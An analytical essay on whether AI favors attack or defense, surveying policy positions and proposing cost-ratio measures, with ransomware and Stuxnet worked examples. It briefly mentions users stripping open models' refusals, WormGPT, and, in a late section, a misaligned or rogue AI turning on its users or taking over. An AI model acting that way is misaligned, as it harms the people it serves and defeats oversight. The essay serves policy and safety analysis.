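# Measures that could settle whether AI favors attack or defense

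## The dispute between halting AI and spreading it

The offense–defense balance is how hard it is to attack something successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent the attack. The phrase comes from the study of war. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), it refers to the factual question of whether AI systems, as they get better at finding software flaws or at biology, help people who would do harm more than people who would stop them.

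Suppose, for example, that a $50 bicycle lock stops any thief who does not bring heavy tools and spend ten noisy minutes. Most bicycles are then safe, and the balance favors owners. If someone invents a $20 gadget that opens the lock in seconds, the balance shifts to thieves, even though the lock has not changed. But lock makers can also learn from the gadget where their mechanism is weak. The thieves' advantage lasts until the makers redesign the lock and owners replace their old ones. Few bicycles are stolen if this happens before many thieves have the gadget, and many if it takes years.

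People who disagree about how to govern AI often disagree about which of those two stories it will follow. Halt advocates want to stop frontier AI development (work on the most capable models) or keep dangerous AI from spreading, though some who want to limit its spread oppose stopping development. Diffusion advocates want to make AI widely available and counter its misuse with defense and resilience instead of limits on access.

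Much of the dispute concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. A company that serves a model only through its own computers can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, and a skilled user can remove the refusals that the developer trained in. Defenders gain the same freedom, so a hospital can run such a model on its own machines and use it to look for flaws in its own software.

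### The case for stopping or restricting

PauseAI, a campaign group, argues for not building the technology at all, and rests much of its case on the balance between attack and defense. Its *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* examines that balance domain by domain. In computer security, an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them because they cannot know which one the attacker will find. Repair is also slow, because the developer has to fix the bug and publish the update, and then every user has to install it, which can take months. In biology, a virus copies itself, whereas people have to manufacture and deliver a vaccine. A system far more intelligent than humans might also invent weapons that nobody can now describe or prepare a defense against. PauseAI makes an exception for fake media, where digital signatures could tip the balance toward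 defense. For the rest, it concludes "let's not build this technology in the first place".

Researchers could measure the speed of patching and of vaccine production, though PauseAI gives no figure more precise than "months". Measurement cannot settle the argument from unknown technologies, because no one can test a defense against a weapon that no one has imagined. PauseAI also concedes that by far most people are on the defending side. This weakens the point that an attacker needs only one flaw, since many defenders searching the same software with the same tools may well find that flaw first. They would still need to install the repair in time.

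In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, assess the balance between attack and defense in much the same way but recommend a different policy. Their main example is critical infrastructure such as power grids and water plants, where operators leave known flaws open for years, sometimes decades. This "patch lag" occurs because the system cannot stop running, the software's developer has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version. In biology, they add, cures lag behind new pathogens, and many viruses still have no cure.

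From this they conclude that society should spread a dual-use technology, one with both peaceful and harmful uses, if it favors defense, and restrict it if it favors offense and could cause a catastrophe. For AI, they call for nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. States would track high-end AI chips and stop smuggling, developers would protect model weights from theft, and AI companies would detect and block malicious use.

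Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the same hazardous capabilities that would trigger it, and because no government could verify that its rivals had stopped. They are equally dismissive of a "hands-off" strategy with no restrictions on developers, chips or models. Someone can therefore believe that AI favors attack and still oppose halting its development.

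They note that software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, has little patch lag and can be more resilient. The same flaw-finding model might therefore make a browser safer and a water plant more exposed. Whether AI favors attack probably depends on the target, and a figure that averages over both targets would describe neither.

### The case for spreading AI and hardening society

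In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts most of the restrictionists' premises. She agrees that advanced AI could make devastating attacks much easier, that enough people would attempt them, that society cannot now reliably stop them, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions. But she denies that lasting restriction is the remedy.

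The reason is that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but once someone has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls fast. A policy aimed at the frontier therefore requires monitoring a few huge projects, while one aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox, requires monitoring more projects every year. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end by scrutinizing anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In AI, Toner writes, what needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

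Toner would use that interval as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare for it. Toner favors keeping new frontier models private for a while to lengthen the buffer, and objects only to treating the delay as a permanent solution. Toner does not promise that the plan will work, and writes "I don't particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, amid economic and political upheaval.

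Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, prioritize resilience over restriction more firmly. The two Princeton computer scientists are known for the thesis that AI is a "normal technology" whose economic effects will arrive slowly because organizations take time to change how they work. They do not apply this reasoning to misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organization to adopt anything. Their argument about misuse instead "depends on the offense-defense balance".

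Their evidence is mostly historical. Internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and people responded by paying for reports of flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically and patching it better. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools for finding flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

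The two authors say that this history carries over only in part. They concede that attackers completely had the upper hand for a time in the early years, that fifteen-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites, and that government action might plausibly have reduced the harm. They expect that AI may upset the balance again, and they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as the places at real risk. These overlap heavily with the targets that worry Hendrycks and his co-authors. The two sides disagree less about who is vulnerable than about whether money and effort can protect them soon enough.

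Kapoor and Narayanan allow that restriction might help in the short run, but they object that it depends on a single chokepoint. They put the gap between the frontier and what the public can use at no more than a few months, given open-weight models and the paid access that leading companies sell. To enforce nonproliferation seriously, governments would have to control both, and one breakthrough in cheap training could still undo those controls. Their "few months" is shorter than Toner's "couple of years" because it refers to a capability's arrival anywhere within public reach, while Toner's figure refers to its arrival on a home computer.

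Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to change the balance between attack and defense. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) proposed "defensive acceleration", which means advancing technology while favoring the kinds that protect people. He thinks delay does great harm, and points out that a century of gains in life expectancy dwarfs even the losses of the world wars. But he treats AI as a special case, a new type of mind that might overtake humans and could conceivably end humanity.

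Buterin used geography to explain the idea the following year in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, an interview with Rob Wiblin on the *80,000 Hours* podcast. He argued that mountains helped to protect Switzerland and its freedoms, while the open Mongolian steppe bred a mentality of conquering others before they conquer you, and that technology can make the world more like the mountains. His examples in biology include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccine development and testing wastewater for unusual pathogens, and he complained that governments were neglecting measures that would cost perhaps $5 billion at most. He also makes a political case against a pause, arguing that enforcing one would take something close to global government and that many factions would try to seize that power once it existed.

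Buterin doesn't fit neatly into either camp. Jaupi reports in *Vitalik Calls for "Soft Pause" on AI Development to Mitigate Risks* that Buterin has also proposed a temporary limit on industrial-scale AI computing. Buterin suggested to Wiblin that domains where defense leads can compensate for domains where offense leads. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that strong computer security does nothing against a biological weapon. The objection seems right for catastrophic attacks, which is another reason to measure each domain separately.

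### The middle position of 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a position between the camps. In September 2026, he called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, he outlined legislation to achieve this (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). It would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and auditing, and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. It would also limit how fast AI can improve AI and control the pace of frontier development as a whole.

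*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main clauses. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would carry out mandatory tests, and the government could block a model's training, internal use or release. The speed limit is a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

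Amodei opposes a general pause, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be developed safely. Anthropic's first step is smaller than the proposal. It will wait 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), and it has put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended that delay as "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

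Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, welcomes the waiting period but finds it too short. Using its model, the group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks, though both estimates are very uncertain. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown with China.

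The waiting period restricts one use of a new model but does not restrict public access to it. It may delay the next dangerous capability, giving defenders more time before it arrives, but it does not in itself lengthen the gap between a model's first appearance and its spread. The power to block releases could lengthen that gap. Amodei also notes that how easily someone can misuse a model depends on the safeguards its developer built, and that the same models may be among the best tools for defense. The balance between attack and defense therefore depends partly on policy, and a measurement made while companies guard their strongest models may be a poor guide once anyone can download them.

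### Why both camps need the answer

If defenders with the same models can fix vulnerabilities before attackers use them, wide access is tolerable. It may even protect people, because hospitals and small software firms would also get tools that restriction would deny them. If defenders cannot keep up, wide access is dangerous, because each new user is a possible attacker whom nobody can stop. Hendrycks and colleagues say that advocates of open release rely on the belief that AI's capabilities favor defense, while their own argument relies on that belief being false.

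That makes the balance a candidate for what debaters call a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. It is not the only one, since fear of losing control of AI, or of giving governments too much power, could survive any finding about attack and defense. Three measures could put numbers on it, and a fourth checks those numbers against events:

- The attacker-to-defender cost ratio is the attacker's cost of reaching a stated goal divided by the defender's cost of preventing it (the gadget's price against that of a better lock).
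- Countermeasure time runs from a capability's first appearance until a working defense is in place on a stated share of targets (the months until most bicycles have the new lock).
- Residual attack success is the share of attacks that still succeed against the best available defense, for a stated number of attempts (how often the gadget opens the new lock).
- Realized harm is the damage that attacks actually do (the number of stolen bicycles).

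## Turning the dispute into claims that a measurement could test

The claim that "AI favors offense" is too vague to test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, warns that the offense–defense balance can shift unpredictably. To test whether it has shifted, researchers would first have to specify the attackers, the defenders, and what the attackers are trying to do. Otherwise, two people could argue about the claim without contradicting each other, because one may be thinking of a teenager who writes phishing emails and the other of an intelligence agency inside a power grid.

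A claim that AI favors attack or defense becomes testable once it specifies the domain, the attacker, the defender, the attacker's goal, the AI capability level and the date.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) come close to this format in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine scenarios of computer attack, each with its own attacker, target and method, and graded the attackers on a five-step scale from hobbyists to the most capable states. They used scores on two sets of test problems to represent the AI level. Cybench has 40 hacking-competition puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that a model must detect, exploit or patch. For each scenario, they estimated four quantities, first without AI and then at rising AI levels: how many attackers there are, how often each one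 tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of the time than without it. AI did not consistently help either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers more. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which rest heavily on the judgment of experts and of language models imitating experts. Their estimates also cover only the risk that AI adds when every attacker makes full use of it. Judging whether AI favors attack or defense would also require an estimate of how much the same AI helps the target.

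### A ransomware crew and a regional hospital

One example is the slogan that open-weight AI favors criminals over hospitals. The domain is ransomware, software that locks an organization's files until the organization pays. The attacker might be a crew of five people with $50,000 and no government backing. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes crews that already use AI agents. They exploited systems at the edge of their victims' networks, stole data and targeted an estimated 62 organizations. People approved the agents' work, so a description of the attacker has to include human skill and working hours as well as the AI model.

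The defender is a hospital with 300 beds. Whoever writes the claim has to choose between the hospital's current protection and the best it could buy, because the answers may differ. If the crew gets in through an old flaw that nobody patched, a defense existed but the hospital was slow to use it.

The goal should be an event that an outsider can observe, such as a hospital diverting ambulances, rather than "compromising the hospital." SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026) reports that the University of New Mexico Health System sent ambulances to other hospitals, told people not to come to its main hospital in Albuquerque, and canceled appointments at more than 30 clinics. Diverted ambulances are easy to count, whatever tools were used in an incident.

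"Open-weight AI" covers models of very different strength, so the claim should name one. In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released that June by the Chinese company Z.ai, was the strongest open-weight model at hacking. It performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on longer exercises in simulated networks. An attack on a hospital is more like the longer exercises, so a score on narrow tasks would probably overstate what the crew could do. The claim should also specify which AI the hospital uses, since the hospital can pay for closed models that are stronger than GLM-5.2.

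The date matters because "current AI" soon refers to different models. According to Murray and colleagues' figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from that September, solved about 60%.

Those choices turn the slogan into a claim: in the first half of 2027, a five-person crew with GLM-5.2 and $50,000 can force a 300-bed hospital to divert ambulances for at least 24 hours, and can do it for less than the hospital would have to spend to prevent it with the best tools on sale. Nobody will test that on a working hospital, so testers would need a replica of its network. Their result would apply to real hospitals only to the extent that the replica had the same old machines, busy staff and forgotten accounts.

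This claim is about whether attack is cheaper than defense. People who say that AI favors offense may instead mean that AI shifts the balance toward attack. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, writing about war in 1998, used "offense dominant" to mean that attack is easier than usual, though perhaps still harder than defense. In his view, conquest is almost never easier than defense.

The two meanings can give opposite answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose that without AI the attack costs $40,000 and preventing it costs $800,000, a ratio of 0.05. With AI on both sides, the attack costs $10,000 and prevention costs $100,000, a ratio of 0.1. AI has then shifted the balance toward defense, although the attack still costs a tenth as much as prevention. The hospital may also suffer more attacks than before, because more crews can afford $10,000. A claim about change therefore needs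 a baseline, either the same crew and hospital without the AI or the same crew and hospital with last year's AI.

### Why there is no single balance

The answer for this crew and this hospital may not hold if any one of the six parts changes.

| Part | A different choice | Why the answer may change |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Biology | Backups restore files but do not cure patients |
| Attacker | An intelligence agency | It can spend far more and wait for years |
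| Defender | A large bank | It has a full-time security team |
| Goal | Copying patient records | Backups do not stop theft |
| AI level | A stronger closed model for the crew | The hospital loses its advantage in tools |
| Date | Two years later | Both sides have new models, and the hospital may have replaced old machines |

Even between the same two parties, the attacker-to-defender cost ratio depends on the goal and on who attacks. Suppose a flat country wants to seize half of its mountainous neighbor, and would have to spend $3 for every $1 the neighbor spends on defense. The ratio is 3:1, which favors defense. If the flat country wanted all of its neighbor's territory, the neighbor would have to spread its troops thinly, and the ratio might fall to 1:1. If the neighbor attacked instead, it might need to spend only $1 for every $6 the flat country spends on defense, a ratio of 1:6, because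 the flat country has no natural barriers.

When either side could strike first, multiplying the ratios for the two directions gives a compound balance. Here it is 3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2, or 1:2, which favors offense. To match $1 of its opponent's spending, the flat country must spend $6 on defense but only $3 on attack, and the mountainous country must spend about 33 cents on defense but only about 17 cents on attack. Defense costs each country twice as much as attack, so both have a reason to strike first, even though the mountains make one of them hard to invade.

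The compound balance suits rivals such as two intelligence agencies that break into each other's networks. It isn't useful in the ransomware example, because hospitals do not attack ransomware crews.

Combining different conflicts into one figure is harder. Suppose the flat country builds walls that raise its balance from 1:6 to 1:1, so that the compound balance with its neighbor becomes 3:1. A third country has biological weapons that it has never dared to use because the disease might spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear, and the compound balance between the flat country and the third country drops to 1:50. One way to average the two conflicts is the geometric mean. This is the square root of 3 × 1/50, or about 1:4, which favors offense.

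That average is open to doubt. The ordinary mean of the same two numbers is about 1.5, which favors defense. The geometric mean is better for ratios because it favors the same side whichever side's cost is the numerator. But it counts every conflict equally, whether a border village or a million lives are at stake. It also depends on which conflicts one includes. If the flat country had ten more quiet borders at 3:1, the average would rise to about 2:1 in favor of defense, but the third country would be as dangerous as before.

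A study of war gives another reason for caution. Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, tested whether shifts in the offense-defense balance of the whole international system had an important effect on how often states fought wars or had militarized disputes. Their results cast doubt on the theory. The theory may be wrong, or a single number for the whole system may hide the conflicts that matter.

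It may be better to add up harm than to average ratios. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) does this by multiplying, for each type of attack, the number of attempts (N), the probability that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm from each success (h). It then subtracts the same product for a world without AI and sums the differences:

Added harm = Σ (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

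If 100 ransomware attempts a year succeed 2% of the time and each success costs $5 million, the expected harm is $10 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 400 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $60 million, an increase of $50 million. The same sum can include biological attacks, with far fewer attempts and far greater harm per success, so the total reflects severity.

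Nobody knows N or h for attacks that have never happened, and one large guess can outweigh the rest of the sum. When Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts for estimates, the experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. This is partly expected because a probability cannot exceed 1, but the quantities have no such limit, so errors in them can also distort the sum more.

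Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, set pairs aside and treat society as a whole as the party that a new AI system affects, because the effects of a release are global. They list six factors that influence whether a system mostly threatens or protects it:

- Raw capability is the range of things the system can do and how well it does them, leaving safeguards aside.
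- Accessibility and control cover who can use the system as it stands, and on what terms.
- Adaptability is how easily people can modify the system, retrain it or compress it into a smaller one.
- Proliferation, diffusion and release methods cover how the system spreads and how readily people can build it into other products.
- Safeguards and mitigations include trained refusals, monitoring and audits.
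- Sociotechnical context includes regulation, international tension, public awareness and the state of infrastructure.

One of the cases is GPT-J, a fairly small open model that anyone could download. It became the basis for WormGPT, a model for cybercriminals. Access and adaptability probably mattered more in this case than capability.

The list helps show what a six-part claim leaves out. For example, "GLM-5.2" does not fully describe an AI level unless we also specify whether the crew has removed the model's refusals. But the factors do not show which side gains. In Corsi and colleagues' worked example on disinformation, an easily modified model lets propagandists remove its filters and lets defenders update their detectors. Corsi and colleagues leave measurable indicators for each factor to future work. They also accept that one system can favor offense in one domain and defense in another,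 which counts against looking for a single answer for society.

### The frontier and a fixed capability

An AI level can be fixed, like that of GLM-5.2, or moving, like that of "the best model in the world". Toner calls these "fixed-capability targets" and "frontier targets" when a policy aims at them. Someone worried that a novice could hack a power grid cares about a fixed capability, because the harm doesn't depend on how the model that helped ranks against others. The frontier matters for questions about how fast AI is advancing.

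In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain how AI capabilities can spread while the biggest spenders stay ahead. They write a model's performance p as a function of the money i that its developer spends on computing for training, p = f(i). Better chips and algorithms raise f every year. This lowers the cost of reaching any given p, which they call the access effect, so more people can afford it. It also raises the p that a given budget buys, which they call the performance effect, so the biggest spenders keep their lead. That lead can widen because their budgets have also grown faster than other people's.

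The access effect can be large. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the necessary computation every nine months. Together, those rates would cut the cost about 160-fold in four years, close to the actual 200-fold drop. Image classifiers are much simpler than today's models, so these figures illustrate how costs fall, but the current rate may differ.

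The gap between open-weight and closed models can look small or large, depending on how it is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier, on a general index of AI ability. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4 months measure how long a fixed level of ability took to reach an open-weight model, not how far the frontier had moved on.

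A measurement of attack and defense has the same limitation, so a result for one matchup of attacker and defender can't be used in place of a result for another. If the hospital, with the best closed model, can keep out a crew that has GLM-5.2, it is protected against that fixed threat, but the protection may not last once crews can download a model as good as the hospital's own. If a company finds that its newest model can break into almost any hospital, hospitals may use that model to find and fix the flaws before criminals have anything similar.

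Some people argue that defenders will be safe as long as they have better models than attackers. Toner thinks this can partly work in some cases. Pilz and colleagues find it plausible for software, where a stronger model might find flaws before weaker models can exploit them, but they warn that biology may favor attackers so heavily that better models would not be enough.

The distinction also limits which policies a measurement can support. Toner calls chip export controls useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. So evidence that small crews with cheap models can shut down hospitals would do little to justify export controls, even though it would show that AI favors offense.

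### Disagreements that no offense–defense measure reaches

A six-part claim needs an attacker and a defender, but losing control of an AI might erase the difference between them. If a misaligned AI (one with goals that its developers did not intend) turned against the people using it, the hospital's own security software could be the attacker. Toner excludes this danger from the case for adaptation because people have long experience with the misuse of powerful tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

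Comparing a trustworthy AI with a rogue one would be difficult because nobody can stage a realistic trial of such a contest. The trustworthy AI would also have to obey the law, while the rogue could steal money and take over computers. If the rogue needed to succeed in only one domain, such as biology, to achieve a takeover, successful defense in every other domain would not prevent it.

Tests on present models also cannot settle what a superintelligence could do. Murray and colleagues asked experts how much AI would help attackers once it could solve test problems of increasing difficulty. Their estimates varied more for the harder problems, so the experts disagreed most about the strongest systems, the ones many Halt advocates fear most. A steady trend in the ratio would be some evidence about the next model, but much weaker evidence about one far beyond it.

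Whether governments could enforce a halt is a factual question, but hospital break-ins provide little evidence about it. Better evidence would come from tracking chips, inspecting data centers and seeing whether rival states keep their promises. How much liberty to give up for safety is partly a question of values. Two people could agree on how many deaths a surveillance program would prevent and still disagree about whether to accept it.

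Both camps have a serious argument that does not rest only on the balance between attack and defense. Halt advocates argue that defenders usually learn from attacks that have succeeded, and that a loss of control might leave no one able to learn. An advantage over criminals would not reassure them much, because it depends on the defenders' own AI doing what the defenders want. When Toner presses people who argue for nonproliferation, many turn out to worry at least as much about an AI takeover as about misuse. Toner suspects that they talk about hackers and terrorists because a takeover sounds wacky. This impression comes from conversations, not a survey, but if it is right, evidence about misuse will change fewer minds than the public debate suggests.

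Diffusion advocates can accept that AI favors attackers and still oppose lasting restrictions. Toner expects the ever-wider monitoring that such restrictions require to be "both ineffective and freedom-damaging". If so, an advantage for attackers would be a reason to spend more on defense, and sooner. Measuring how quickly restricted capabilities spread would test part of this argument, but the objection to surveillance would remain even if they spread slowly. Toner also criticizes open-source advocates who argue only that restriction fails, because that argument does nothing to protect targets such as hospitals.

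## Computing an attacker-to-defender cost ratio

Scholars of war argued about cost ratios long before anyone applied them to AI. Critics of the offense–defense balance complained that its supporters had never agreed on a definition and that nobody could measure it. In response, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They argued that critics had exaggerated the difficulty of measuring it, though they admitted that their own approach might start a new round of criticism.

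Their definition narrows the task, since an analyst only has to estimate two sums of money for one attacker and one defender instead of judging the weapons of a whole era. But they divide by what the defender has already spent, whereas the attacker-to-defender cost ratio divides by what the defender would have to spend to prevent the attack. The two agree only if the defender has spent just enough to leave the outcome in doubt. Defenders often waste money and attackers often overspend, so spending figures from an actual attack may not fit either definition well.

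### Drawing up the two bills

The first step is to define the attacker's goal, including how reliably the attacker must achieve it. Suppose each attempt by the ransomware crew to shut down the 300-bed hospital costs $5,000 and succeeds one time in ten. The crew should expect to spend $50,000 if it keeps trying until it succeeds, but to have a 90% chance of success it must budget for 22 attempts, or $110,000.

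The analyst then lists each side's costs. The crew's costs include working hours, computing, tools, failed attempts and staying hidden. The hospital's include software, staff and the disruption when machines go offline for repairs. The hospital's losses from a successful attack belong on a separate line because they measure harm, not the cost of prevention.

The attacker's and defender's costs should cover the same period. Malone (2012), in *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, estimated both for the 2007 attack on Estonia, in which botnets (networks of hijacked computers) flooded government, bank and news websites. Renting the botnets for four weeks would have cost about $72,000. The government, two banks and three news organizations spent an estimated $30.5 million a year on computer security. Malone compared the full year of security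 spending with the four-week rental and concluded that defenders spent $424 for every $1 of attack. Using one month of security spending, about $2.5 million, reduces that to about $35 for every $1.

The next choice is between total and marginal cost. Total cost is everything a side would pay if it started with nothing, and marginal cost is what it pays for one more step. If the hospital already spends $270,000 a year on security and needs another $30,000 for offline backups to stop this crew, its total cost is $300,000 and its marginal cost is $30,000.

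It is harder to decide how to share costs out. The hospital's security team also stops data thieves and dishonest employees, so ransomware should perhaps bear only part of the bill. The crew can reuse its tools as well. Suppose it pays $40,000 to build them and another $5,000 for each hospital it attacks. The same prices then give four different ratios:

| | Charge ransomware with all hospital security ($300,000) | Charge ransomware with the backups only ($30,000) |
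|---|---|---|
| Crew attacks one hospital ($45,000) | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Crew attacks 20 hospitals ($7,000 each) | 0.02 | 0.23 |

0.23 is probably the most useful of the four ratios for deciding whether to release a model that helps ransomware crews, because the hospital would need the rest of its security anyway and a crew with a working tool will probably attack more than one victim.

Malone's estimate for the whole United States shows how much the ratio can change when an attacker's costs are shared across many targets. One low-budget attacker spends $27,070 and one low-budget company spends $35,625, or $1.32 of defense for every $1 of attack. Malone then multiplies the costs by an estimated 85,630 attackers and 5.7 million companies, and the average rises to about $132. Prices stay the same, but every company must buy its own protection, while one attacker can threaten many companies. The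 multiplication also produces a total defense bill of about $1.8 trillion. This is almost certainly much too high, since a Gartner forecast that Malone cites put security spending at up to $86 billion for 2016, although the bill includes wages that the forecast may leave out.

### Two accounts of Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that the United States and Israel built to sabotage centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. The plant had no connection to the internet, so the worm had to get in on removable media such as USB drives. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Two scholars have since estimated the cost of the attack and reached opposite conclusions.

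Malone assumes that ten people worked on it for four years at average US government pay for information security, which comes to $3.5 million. Computing adds $242,000 and a centrifuge for testing adds $20,000. Malone then adds 25% for secrecy, a markup from a memoir about Lockheed's secret aircraft projects, and arrives at $4.7 million.

Malone had no Iranian security budget to consult, so the defense figure is a series of guesses. The first is Iran's annual nuclear spending, which would be $224 million if Iran spent the same share of its economy as the United States does, $826 million if it spent the same share of its military budget as other nuclear powers do, and $270 million based on a remark in a speech by President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. Malone takes the average, $440 million, and assumes that Iran spent 7.8% of it on security, as the US nuclear security agency did. The result is $34.3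 million, or about $7 for every $1 spent on the attack, which gives a cost ratio of 0.14 and favors offense.

*What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) argues that attackers lose much of their advantage when they target physical machinery instead of information networks. Slayton's later summary of the figures, in *Author’s Response to Article Review 83* (2017), put the attackers' spending on Stuxnet in the hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran's in the tens of millions. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) explains that intelligence was the attackers' greatest expense. They needed to know details such as how Iran's engineers controlled the pressure in the centrifuges. People rarely store such knowledge on a computer, so spies had to collect it on the ground.

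| Entry | Malone | Slayton |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' staff | Ten people for four years | Skilled labor, the largest part of the cost |
| Intelligence | No separate entry | The great expense |
| Attack, total | $4.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Defense, total | $34.3 million | Tens of millions |
| Attacker-to-defender ratio | 0.14 | Roughly 10 |
| Side with the advantage | Offense | Defense |

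The two accounts roughly agree on the cost of defense. They reach opposite verdicts because Slayton's figure for the attackers' costs is at least twenty times Malone's. Malone mentions extensive reconnaissance and tests on live centrifuges, but Malone's estimate leaves out the cost of spies and includes only one centrifuge.

Secrecy explains less of the gap. Malone adds 25% for it, but *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) cites an estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, because the attackers wanted the damage to look like the result of unreliable equipment. Even if hiding it took three quarters of the budget, Malone's total would rise to only about $15 million, less than half of the defense figure.

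Team size matters more. At Malone's rates, each person costs about $117,000 a year, including computing and secrecy. The attack would have cost as much as the defense with about 73 people instead of ten, and $100 million with about 213. Two governments could plausibly have employed that many spies, programmers and nuclear engineers over four years. Slayton's attack figure is therefore more believable than Malone's, although Slayton presents it only as an order of magnitude.

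The defense figure is less reliable than the agreement between the two accounts suggests. Malone counts physical protection as well as computer security, because both mattered at an isolated plant, and compares one year of defense costs with four years of attack costs. The US agency spent only about 0.26% of its budget on information security. If Iran did the same for four years, it spent $4.5 million, almost exactly what Malone thinks the attack cost. If physical protection counts too, four years of defense cost $137 million, or $29 for every $1 spent on the attack. Including physical protection therefore lowers Malone's ratio from about 1 to 0.03.

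Counting Iran's losses as a defense cost could distort the ratio further. It would make the attack look cheaper relative to defense, even though the attack would have been no easier to carry out. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reported that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, possibly because of the worm. At Malone's price of $20,000 each, these would add about $20 million to the defense bill.

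Both accounts are also biased because they count what each side spent on an attack that succeeded. The attackers may have needed less than they spent, especially if they had been willing to let Iran know that the damage was sabotage. Iran would have had to spend more to stop the worm, unless it could have done so by spending the same money better. Both errors make the ratio too high, which makes defense look stronger than it was. The true ratio is probably below Slayton's 10, though nobody knows by how much. For an attack that failed, the same method would make the ratio too low.

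Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. Slayton replies that people study the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl because they were influential rather than typical, and that many states would like to do what Stuxnet did. This is a good reason to study Stuxnet, but it doesn't show that Stuxnet's cost ratio applies to ransomware.

The two also disagree about whether better data will come. Valeriano hopes for databases of known breaches and for results from war games. Slayton answers that successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which are part of the cost. Slayton asked an organizer of the US National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts a breach takes. The organizers had not counted, because recording each attempt would have distracted the participants. AI agents may ease this problem, since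 whoever runs them gets a bill that includes the failed attempts.

### What the goal is worth

Even a correct cost ratio does not predict whether anyone will attack. Slayton therefore recommends comparing net benefits, meaning the value each side places on the outcome minus its cost. In the Stuxnet case, both sides seem to have valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year, so Slayton doubts that either side paid much attention to cost.

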